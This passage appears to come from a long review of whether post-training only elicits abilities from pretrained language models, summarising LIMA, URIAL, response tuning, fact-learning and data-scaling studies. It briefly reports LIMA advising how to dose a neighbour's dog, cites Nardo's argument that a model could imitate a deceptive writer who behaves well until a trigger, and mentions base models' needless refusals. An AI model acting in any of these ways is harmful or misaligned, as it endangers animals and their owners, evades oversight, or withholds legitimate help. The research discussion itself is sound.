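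LIMA was weakest on safety. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

### Comparing models token by token

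The success of a small training set is only indirect evidence about what training changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions directly. They had the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

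Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and human feedback. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The researchers call the remaining 7.8% of positions "shifted". In two other pairs of models, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

The shifted tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry", or the "Thank" that opens "Thank you for asking". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the two models mostly agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on the dog's weight and length. The models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

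So the tuned models were mostly not retrieving facts that the base models lacked. This is good evidence for the claim about where knowledge comes from, but the percentages understate the change. In a 250-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 56 positions. At each position, it was also given everything the tuned model had written so far, so the test shows that a base model can continue a good answer but doesn't show that it could have produced one alone.

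Even a few changed tokens can matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Knowing which of the other 5% to change, and how, may take most of the skill in chess. This is less of a concern when the shifted tokens are words like "However", but in a long mathematical proof they might be the steps the proof depends on.

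### Aligning a model with a prompt

If a base model needs only a little guidance, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and then gives three questions with example answers. The answers first engage with the question, then list the main points and end with a summary. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the answer offers sympathy, a warning and some better suggestions. The prompt is the same for every user, and the model's weights don't change.

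Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts, 200 of them about safety. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With a plain template, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the official chat version's 4.47. On two stronger base models, URIAL outscored official tuning, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Llama-2-70B's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96.

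These results show that a base model can act as a competent assistant without any change to its weights, but not that a prompt can replace all post-training. Ratings of clarity and engagement depend directly on style, which is what the three examples demonstrated. Lin and colleagues expect that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

The tie with official tuning also didn't last. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models, with a standard test called MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and each reply gets a score out of 10:

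| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had used, is the only model here whose first replies score higher with URIAL than with tuning. Second replies with URIAL are much worse, probably because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-up questions, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more single-exchange examples improved first replies, but performance levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

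Some of URIAL's success also came from how Lin and colleagues picked each token, which was to take the most probable one after penalizing words that had already appeared. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for URIAL as a method, but if anything it strengthens the case for the hypothesis, because a base model that does nearly as well without examples can't have much left to learn about answering simple questions.

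### Following instructions without learning to

Ordinary instruction tuning shows a model requests and suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of this training to see which ones matter. They used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2-7B and an early OLMo, and compared each resulting model with the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the LIMA examples. A language model judged which of two answers was better, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

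In *response tuning*, models were trained on LIMA's good responses without the requests they answered. In *single-task finetuning*, models were trained on both requests and responses, but only for one narrow kind of task, and were then tested on general requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
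| LIMA responses without requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning worked nearly as well as ordinary tuning, so the models didn't need examples to learn which response goes with which request. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the models could have learned the requests from responses that repeated them. Slightly under 10% of the responses did this, and removing the repetition made almost no difference.

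Their explanation is that base models already have what they call the response ranking capability. For a request and its response, and an unrelated response taken from another pair, it means that

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{unrelated response} \mid \text{request})$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the Llama base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning. Some invented numbers show how this helps. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a weight of 1 to writing another request, 0.01 to the recipe and 0.0001 to a biography of Napoleon. It will nearly always write another request. If response tuning then multiplies the weight of everything that looks like a response by a thousand, the recipe's weight becomes 10 and the biography's 0.1. The model now usually writes the recipe, although the tuning didn't teach it to match recipes with requests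 for them.

The ranking test is fairly easy, since a response about tiramisu shares many words with a request about tiramisu. It shows that base models can recognize a relevant response, but not that they can tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in prompts. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL's three answers without their questions did about as well as the full pairs (6.94 against 6.99), while the questions without answers scored 5.90. Pairing the questions with the wrong answers scored even lower, at 5.04.

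More surprisingly, models tuned on a single task could still answer unrelated requests. A model tuned on poems wrote a sensible prose answer when asked how US states got their names. Models tuned on school mathematics did the same, though they often ended with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in their training data do. They followed the mathematical style closely only when the request resembled a school mathematics problem. Models tuned on chess were the exception and responded to almost everything with a chess game.

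This goes further than the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it. They thought that alignment teaches a model which format to use, but the poetry model answered the question about US states in a format that was absent from its fine-tuning data. Shifting the model away from ordinary web text seems to have been enough to produce that answer. Developers therefore can't rely on narrow training to keep a model's behavior narrow, and Hewitt and colleagues advise them to test such a model as carefully as a general chatbot. The win rates of 10% to 30% are still far from parity, so training on suitable responses does help.

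To find out how small the push can be, they wrote three rules by hand and trained nothing. One rule makes the end of the answer steadily more probable as it gets longer. Another raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens, including "I" and "should", which base models tended to use in needless refusals. The third penalises any token that has already appeared. The rules give each possible next token *w* a score, which they convert into a probability and multiply by the base model's:

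$$p_{\text{adapted}}(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here *x* is the text so far and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of +4 makes a token about 55 times more probable relative to one with a score of zero. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best single-task version. Removing any one of them cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no facts and no understanding of requests, so both must have come from the base model.

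One worry about all of these experiments is that the base models may already have seen instructions before fine-tuning, as Olmo 3 had. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, so they included the early OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. It behaved much like Llama 2.

### Why a larger model might need fewer examples

People who hold the superficial view often expect larger or better pretrained models to need fewer examples. On this view, the examples only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities is wanted, whereas the number needed to teach a skill would depend on how hard the skill is. A better pretrained model has more of the required abilities and probably already gives good answers a higher probability, so fewer examples should be enough. Lin and colleagues reason similarly when they conclude that SFT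 and human feedback may matter less than people had thought "when the base LLMs are well-pretrained".

This is an inference that LIMA didn't test. Zhou and colleagues used a 65-billion-parameter model for the main experiment and a 7-billion-parameter model for the experiments on data. They never compared the two on increasing amounts of the same data. Their only hint is a footnote, which reports that the smaller model could learn from 1,000 examples but trained more stably with at least 2,000. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B did well with a single example in its prompt (4.62, against 4.74 with three), but they published no one-example score for the 7-billion-parameter version.

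In Zhao and colleagues' scores for first replies, the gap between URIAL and official tuning is smaller for the larger model in both Llama families. But on second replies, the gap is larger for Llama-3-70B than for Llama-3-8B, and largest for GPT-4. The official versions also differ in how much post-training they had, so a wide gap might reflect better tuning rather than a base model that is harder to prompt.

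The hypothesis doesn't strictly require larger models to need less data. If every model has only a simple format to learn, a small model and a large one might both saturate at about 1,000 examples, with the large one giving better answers because it knows more. The data to target would still differ, because the small model might need many more examples to reach the large one's score, or might never reach it.

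### The objection on LessWrong

A few weeks after LIMA came out, Nardo (2023) criticized it in *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Nardo had hoped the hypothesis was true, because developers might then be able to build a safe and competent question-answering system by pretraining on the internet and fine-tuning on a curated set of safe, competent answers.

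Nardo's main complaint was that Zhou and colleagues asked people which answers they preferred and ran no standard benchmarks. Users also care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write Python that meets a specification, and crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to either. Nardo also objected to the headline figure, that LIMA's answers were equivalent to GPT-4's or preferred to them in 43% of cases, because it counts ties in LIMA's favour. Nardo split the ties with a simple statistical model and estimated that people would prefer LIMA to Alpaca 64% of the time, but to Claude only 34% of the time and to GPT-4 29%.

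Some commenters thought this too harsh. One pointed out that benchmarks have their own problems, such as questions leaking into training data. The same commenter said that GPT-4, as the best model available, was a very hard standard. Another argued that a test like MMLU measures capabilities, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve.

That last reply is right about MMLU, but it is also a reason to have run the test. If capabilities come from pretraining, LIMA and a heavily tuned version of the same base model should get similar scores on capability benchmarks, and a large difference would count against the hypothesis. Preference ratings are a weaker test because raters reward a clear and helpful format, which everyone agrees 1,000 examples can teach. Nardo's objection therefore holds against the broad version of the corollary, in which a small set is enough for whatever users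 want. It is weaker against a narrow version, in which a small set is enough to produce answers that people like. Critics have since measured how much fine-tuning various tasks need, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues report many tasks where performance levels off only after extensive fine-tuning.

Nardo's last point, headed *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, is about safety. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including harmful and deceptive ones. A deceptive writer might behave well until some trigger appears, so a small set of good examples fits such a writer just as well as an honest one. Nardo concluded that simple fine-tuning can't ensure that a model never gives harmful answers, and thought that RLHF could in theory do better because it makes the model something other than a predictor of text.

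A commenter replied that the hypothesis is about where abilities come from and what alignment teaches, not about ensuring anything, so a model could fit it perfectly and still occasionally give a harmful answer. Nardo answered that the hypothesis fails if its corollary fails, whatever else it means. But he conceded that Zhou and colleagues never defined "sufficiently", and LIMA passes if responding safely 80% of the time is sufficient.

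The commenter is right about the wording, and Zhou and colleagues didn't claim that LIMA was reliable. They wrote that it was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. Nardo's argument shares much of their view, since the harmful writers come from pretraining and fine-tuning fails only because it doesn't select the honest ones firmly enough. Selecting a behaviour that holds up under every prompt could take far more than 1,000 examples, even if none of them teaches the model anything new.

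## The opposing view: post-training teaches skills and facts

If fine-tuning only shows a model which format to use, extra examples should soon stop helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) based their case against the hypothesis on this prediction in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They take the hypothesis to consist of three claims: a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, post-training is largely about style and adds no capabilities, and performance on a task saturates after a small number of examples. This version is stricter than the original, in which a little knowledge can come from post-training and there is no claim about saturation.

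### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on four kinds of task with checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that take two steps of factual reasoning, short Python programs, and instructions with precise constraints. They increased the number of training examples from zero to 100, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 10,000, or to the full dataset if it was smaller. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and the two-step question dataset has 2,700.

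Accuracy *P* rose roughly as a power of the number of examples *D*:

$$P = a \, D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 8B on school mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The formula then gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The fitted values of *b* also show how much ten times the examples would raise each model's accuracy, as a percentage of what it was before:

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B |
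| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-step questions | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| Python programs | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instructions, Conifer data | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instructions, Dolly data | 12% | 16% | 17% |

The mathematics results are hard to reconcile with early saturation. The Python results for Llama-3 8B are much closer to it, since increasing the examples from 100 to 10,000 raises the score only from about 33% to 40%. The two rows for instructions use the same test, but the Conifer examples contain detailed constraints like those in the test and the Dolly examples mostly don't. How much each example helps therefore depends on what it contains as well as on the task.

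A model might have seen GSM8K's test questions in pretraining, so Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the mathematics test on a private set of similar problems and found a similar trend. Better base models scored higher at every amount of fine-tuning data, and the largest models' scores tended to rise more steeply as the data increased.

The power law can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The curve for Llama-3 8B would reach 100% at about 280,000 mathematics problems, so it must flatten before then. The experiment shows that several tasks are far from saturated at a few thousand examples, but not where they saturate.

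### Format errors and reasoning errors

A model might need thousands of examples just to learn a complicated format. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave after training on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the examples. The fine-tuning data taught the models to break a problem into smaller questions, answer each one, and then give the final answer after a marker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each wrong answer separately for formatting errors and reasoning errors, and in mathematics also for arithmetic errors.

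Format errors dropped sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. So the superficial view seems right about format, but learning format can't explain the later gains.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, with an r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics. This adds little evidence, because they counted reasoning errors only among wrong answers. Most wrong answers to a mathematics problem contain some faulty reasoning, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would fall together whatever the cause.

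### Preference ratings against benchmarks

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the kind of benchmark test that Nardo had criticised LIMA for omitting. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They scored both models for accuracy and asked GPT-4o which model's answer was better, using the prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | School mathematics | Two-step questions |
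| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy, task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge chose the LIMA-trained answer | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge chose the task-trained answer | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge chose neither | 14.2% | 23% |

In mathematics, the judge almost always chose the LIMA-trained model, which was right a third as often as the task-trained one. Given that gap in accuracy, the task-trained model was right and the LIMA-trained one wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions. Even if every "neither" verdict fell on those questions, the judge still picked a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the whole test. On the two-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model. Preference ratings can therefore favor the more accurate model on one task and the less accurate model on another, and readers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

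The likely cause is that LIMA-style answers read like a helpful chatbot's, while the GSM8K solutions are terse. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much style affects scores by altering a model's answers and having another model judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Shortening the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them sarcastically without changing the facts lowered it by 96%.

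They also asked judges to rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999) and less closely, though still strongly, with correctness (0.88).

A flat curve of helpfulness scores, like the one in the LIMA experiments, is therefore compatible with both views. Feuer and colleagues also compared many publicly available post-training methods on 19 benchmarks with known answers, and found that the amount of SFT data and the variety of its prompts best predicted improvement.

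### Teaching a model the news

Mathematics tests can't cleanly separate abilities learned in post-training from those the base model already had, because base models are trained on a lot of mathematics. Recent news makes the separation easier, since pretraining data can't include events that hadn't happened when it was collected. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is.

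They compared the base model with a version they had already fine-tuned on two-step reasoning, using only older facts. They then gave both models the news, either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Accuracy | Direct, base | Direct, reasoning-trained | Two-step, base | Two-step, reasoning-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the news | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
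| After fine-tuning on it | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

The models were fine-tuned on the direct questions, so high scores on them afterwards mostly show memorisation. On the two-step questions, which are a better test, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points in one model and 28 in the other, so both had learned some of the news well enough to use it. This is evidence against the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining.

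Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training on reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new facts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The reasoning-trained model was ahead by 15 points before it saw any news and by 18 points afterwards, so most of its lead did not come from learning the events. It scored 32% on direct questions about events it had never read about, which suggests that some answers were guessable. When the event was in the prompt, the lead grew to 37 points. Training on reasoning clearly helped the model use facts in its prompt, which could be a new skill or better use of an old one.

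The form of the training text also mattered. After training on the plain event descriptions, as in pretraining, the base model scored only 16% on the two-step questions.

### What new facts cost

A hundred news events are a small test. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that teaching facts through fine-tuning is slow and has side effects. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model short factual questions drawn from Wikidata, each 170 times with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

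The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped there. With more passes the model eventually learned them, and it began to get wrong facts that it had known before. A simple linear formula describes the effect on test accuracy, in percent:

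$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the fine-tuning set, and the two *N*s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning a set of only known facts adds about 7 points, while learning a set of only unknown facts subtracts about 8. Accuracy on well-known facts can fall much further. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

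Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, but they don't accept that fine-tuning teaches only style. The model reached 40.5% accuracy after training on facts it already recalled every time, and 43.6% after training on facts it recalled only some of the time. Both sets had the same format, so the choice of facts must have mattered. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the second set taught the model to use knowledge it recalled less reliably, which is still elicitation.

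The experiment used a single model, and later work suggests that the damage is avoidable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. (Guy Kaplan is not the Kaplan of the pretraining scaling laws.) The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78%. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the model learned nearly as many new facts and its accuracy on those known facts fell by only about 2 points.

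They also trained only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The model learned the question-and-answer format and kept its old knowledge, but learned just 1% of the new facts. Format and facts are therefore partly separable inside the network. The superficial view describes this attention-only run very well, but ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer and teaches facts too.

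Reciting a fact is easier than using it. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) tests this by teaching Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. Some models saw each fact as the same sentence in two formats, while others saw it in 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They gave each answer a strict grade for whether it answered the question and a lenient grade for whether it at least contained the fact.

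With repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, because the models often stated the fact without applying it. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. After learning twenty facts in a row, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. Nobody could have written about Zorvathine before the experiment, so this is very clear evidence that fine-tuning can add usable knowledge. But each fact took two dozen examples, and the models still forgot more than half of the earlier facts.

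### Examples that fine-tuning fails to teach

Models can fail to learn some of the examples they are fine-tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) waited until fine-tuning had converged, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option. Across ten datasets, models consistently failed on an average of 15.3% of the examples.

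Xue and colleagues trace these failures to five causes. The base model may lack background knowledge that an example depends on, or may assign high probability to a claim that contradicts the example. Training examples may contradict one another. Training on later examples may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, or the model may get too little training on rare and complex patterns.

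To test whether the models had failed to learn some topics because they lacked background knowledge, the researchers retrieved documents on those topics and mixed them with general text in a ratio of one to four. They continued pretraining the models on this mixture, then repeated the original fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while extra passes through the fine-tuning data brought only marginal gains.

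This fits the view that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning works best when it builds on what the model already knows. But continued pretraining also happens after the main run, on a modest amount of new text, and it uses the same next-token objective as SFT. The documents may have worked because they explained each topic in many ways, as the 24 varied examples did for Zorvathine. If so, the variety of the text matters more than whether the training stage is called pretraining or fine-tuning. The other causes, such as contradictory or overwritten examples, are ordinary training problems and support neither view.

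### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, most of which ChatGPT users had posted online.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

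The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data 81% of the time. ChatGPT, when it answered a second time, gave a list again 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning algorithm in ChatGPT's usual structure, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors, so the gap between ratings and benchmarks isn't limited to AI judges.

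Supporters of the superficial view can cite this study because extensive fine-tuning changed style but not ability. Gudibande and colleagues agree that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and describe fine-tuning as "a lightweight method to train the model to extract its own knowledge".

Opponents can cite a second experiment in the same paper. Instead of general conversations, the researchers used about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs modelled on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

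| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so targeted data closed more than a third of the gap for the smaller model and more than half for the larger one. Opponents can also point out that the high ratings came from style, as LIMA's may have. But the 6,000 pairs can't have contained many of the test's answers, so they probably taught the models to answer short factual questions from what the models already knew. If so, the improvement was also elicitation, and the general conversations lowered the scores by pushing the models towards the wrong kind of answer.

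### Lambert's position

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training open models at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but thinks post-training is mostly elicitation. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain most of their speed by improving everything around them. His own team raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without redoing most of its pretraining.

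Lambert objects to the word "superficial" and to the lesson that a few examples are enough. In his view, LIMA showed that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations. Those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, and different data can change a model's behaviour far more deeply. He points to base models that learn to write long chains of reasoning through RL on mathematics problems, and then do better on a range of reasoning tests.

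He thinks Raghavendra and colleagues showed that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that "the hardest part today is to know when the skills are entirely new". He considers it safer to assume that pretraining already covered them, and thinks that eliciting a behaviour is for now far more efficient than teaching it.

This position is easier to hold because Lambert defines post-training very broadly, as everything after most of pretraining. That includes midtraining on high-quality web text, which can presumably add knowledge as the rest of pretraining does. Still, he separates two questions that the hypothesis combines: whether post-training draws entirely on latent abilities, and how much data it needs. It could draw entirely on latent abilities and still need a great deal of data.

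### Does continued improvement mean new ability?

The learning curves in mathematics show that a small set of examples doesn't saturate every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis need not imply saturation. Even if it did, a curve that keeps rising wouldn't show that the base model lacked the ability, because the extra examples might be making an existing ability more reliable.

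Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence for this explanation in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on about 7,500 school mathematics problems and had it answer each GSM8K test question 256 times. A single answer was right about half the time, but at least one of the 256 was right for 97.7% of the questions (a measure called pass@256). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two figures were 7.9% and 72.0%.

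Increasing the data to 960,000 synthetic problems for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH raised first-answer accuracy to 82.6% and 40.6%, while pass@256 stayed roughly flat. More data made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally.

Small gains in per-step reliability compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get through eight steps without a mistake 43% of the time. At 97% per step, it will do so 78% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues observed that reasoning errors kept falling over thousands of examples, and this could happen without the model learning any new steps.

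But 256 attempts make for a lenient test. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 256 about 92% of the time, and few people would say that someone who gets one sum in a hundred right can do arithmetic. Some of the correct final answers may also have come from faulty reasoning. The flat result on MATH is more informative than the one on GSM8K, where pass@256 was already so close to 100% that it could barely rise.

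Li and colleagues also sampled only after fine-tuning on thousands of problems, not from the base model. They justified this by citing earlier findings that SFT doesn't add capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Their experiment shows that going from thousands of examples to hundreds of thousands mostly improved reliability, but the first few thousand might still have taught the model something new.

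A model that fails to answer doesn't necessarily lack the ability either. In the experiment with invented facts, some models trained on repeated statements eventually failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet they retained a median of 69% of the original increase in probability for the sentence stating that fact. The opposing view is therefore best supported for facts, because researchers can invent one and be sure that the base model never saw it. It's much harder to invent a mathematical skill that appears nowhere in trillions of tokens of text.

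## Whether larger models need fewer fine-tuning examples

Most studies find that larger models reach a given loss with fewer fine-tuning examples, which matters to anyone choosing between a larger model and a larger dataset. The studies agree less about how much a larger model gains from each additional batch of examples, and there is very little evidence on where models of different sizes stop improving.

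### A law for translation and summarization

The Python experiment behind the transfer view compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), comparing pretrained models of different sizes. They pretrained two families, each with models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. One family trained on about 280 billion tokens of English and German, and the other on 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese, so the models within a family differed in size but not in pretraining text.

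The researchers fine-tuned these models to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarize news articles in four languages. In some runs they trained every weight (full fine-tuning), using between 100,000 and 25 million examples. In others they used LoRA, the small add-on to the network, with 8,000 to 100,000 examples. The losses fitted this law fairly well:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

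*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *E* is the loss floor. The size exponent α and the data exponent β depend on the task and the fine-tuning method. They describe how loss scales, so they aren't comparable with the 0.38 and 0.18 from the Python experiment, which describe how effective data scales.

Two models have the same loss when the product in the denominator is the same for both. This gives the amount of data a second model needs to match a first:

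$$N_1^{\alpha} D_1^{\beta} = N_2^{\alpha} D_2^{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_2 = D_1 \left(\frac{N_1}{N_2}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

So the amount of fine-tuning data needed to reach a target loss falls as a power of model size, and that power is α/β. For full fine-tuning on German translation, α is 0.52 and β is 0.15, which gives a power of about 3.5, so a model twice as large needs about eleven times less data. For example, the formula predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4 million examples reaches a loss 0.256 above the floor. A 2-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss with about 360,000 examples.

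Now keep the model the same and triple its data:

$$\frac{L(N, 3D) - E}{L(N, D) - E} = 3^{-\beta}$$

Tripling the number of German examples removes 15% of the loss above the floor, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 16 billion. The absolute reduction is still smaller for larger models. Going from 1 million to 3 million examples lowers the loss by 0.048 for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.016 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

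The same arithmetic works for the other exponents that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Task and method | Size exponent | Data exponent | Doubling the model divides data to target by | Tripling the data removes this much of the loss above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German translation, full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 | 15% |
| Chinese translation, full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 14% |
| Summaries, full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8 | 9% |
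| German translation, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 | 9% |
| Chinese translation, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 | 3% |
| Summaries, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 | 3% |

The figure of 5,400 is so large because extra data barely changes the loss in that setting, so any improvement from size is equivalent to a huge amount of data. It doesn't show that size matters enormously for Chinese. The same effect inflated the exchange rate for models pretrained on code in the Python experiment. The figure is also very sensitive to the data exponent. If the exponent were 0.035 instead of 0.025, doubling the model would divide the data needed by about 460 instead of 5,400.

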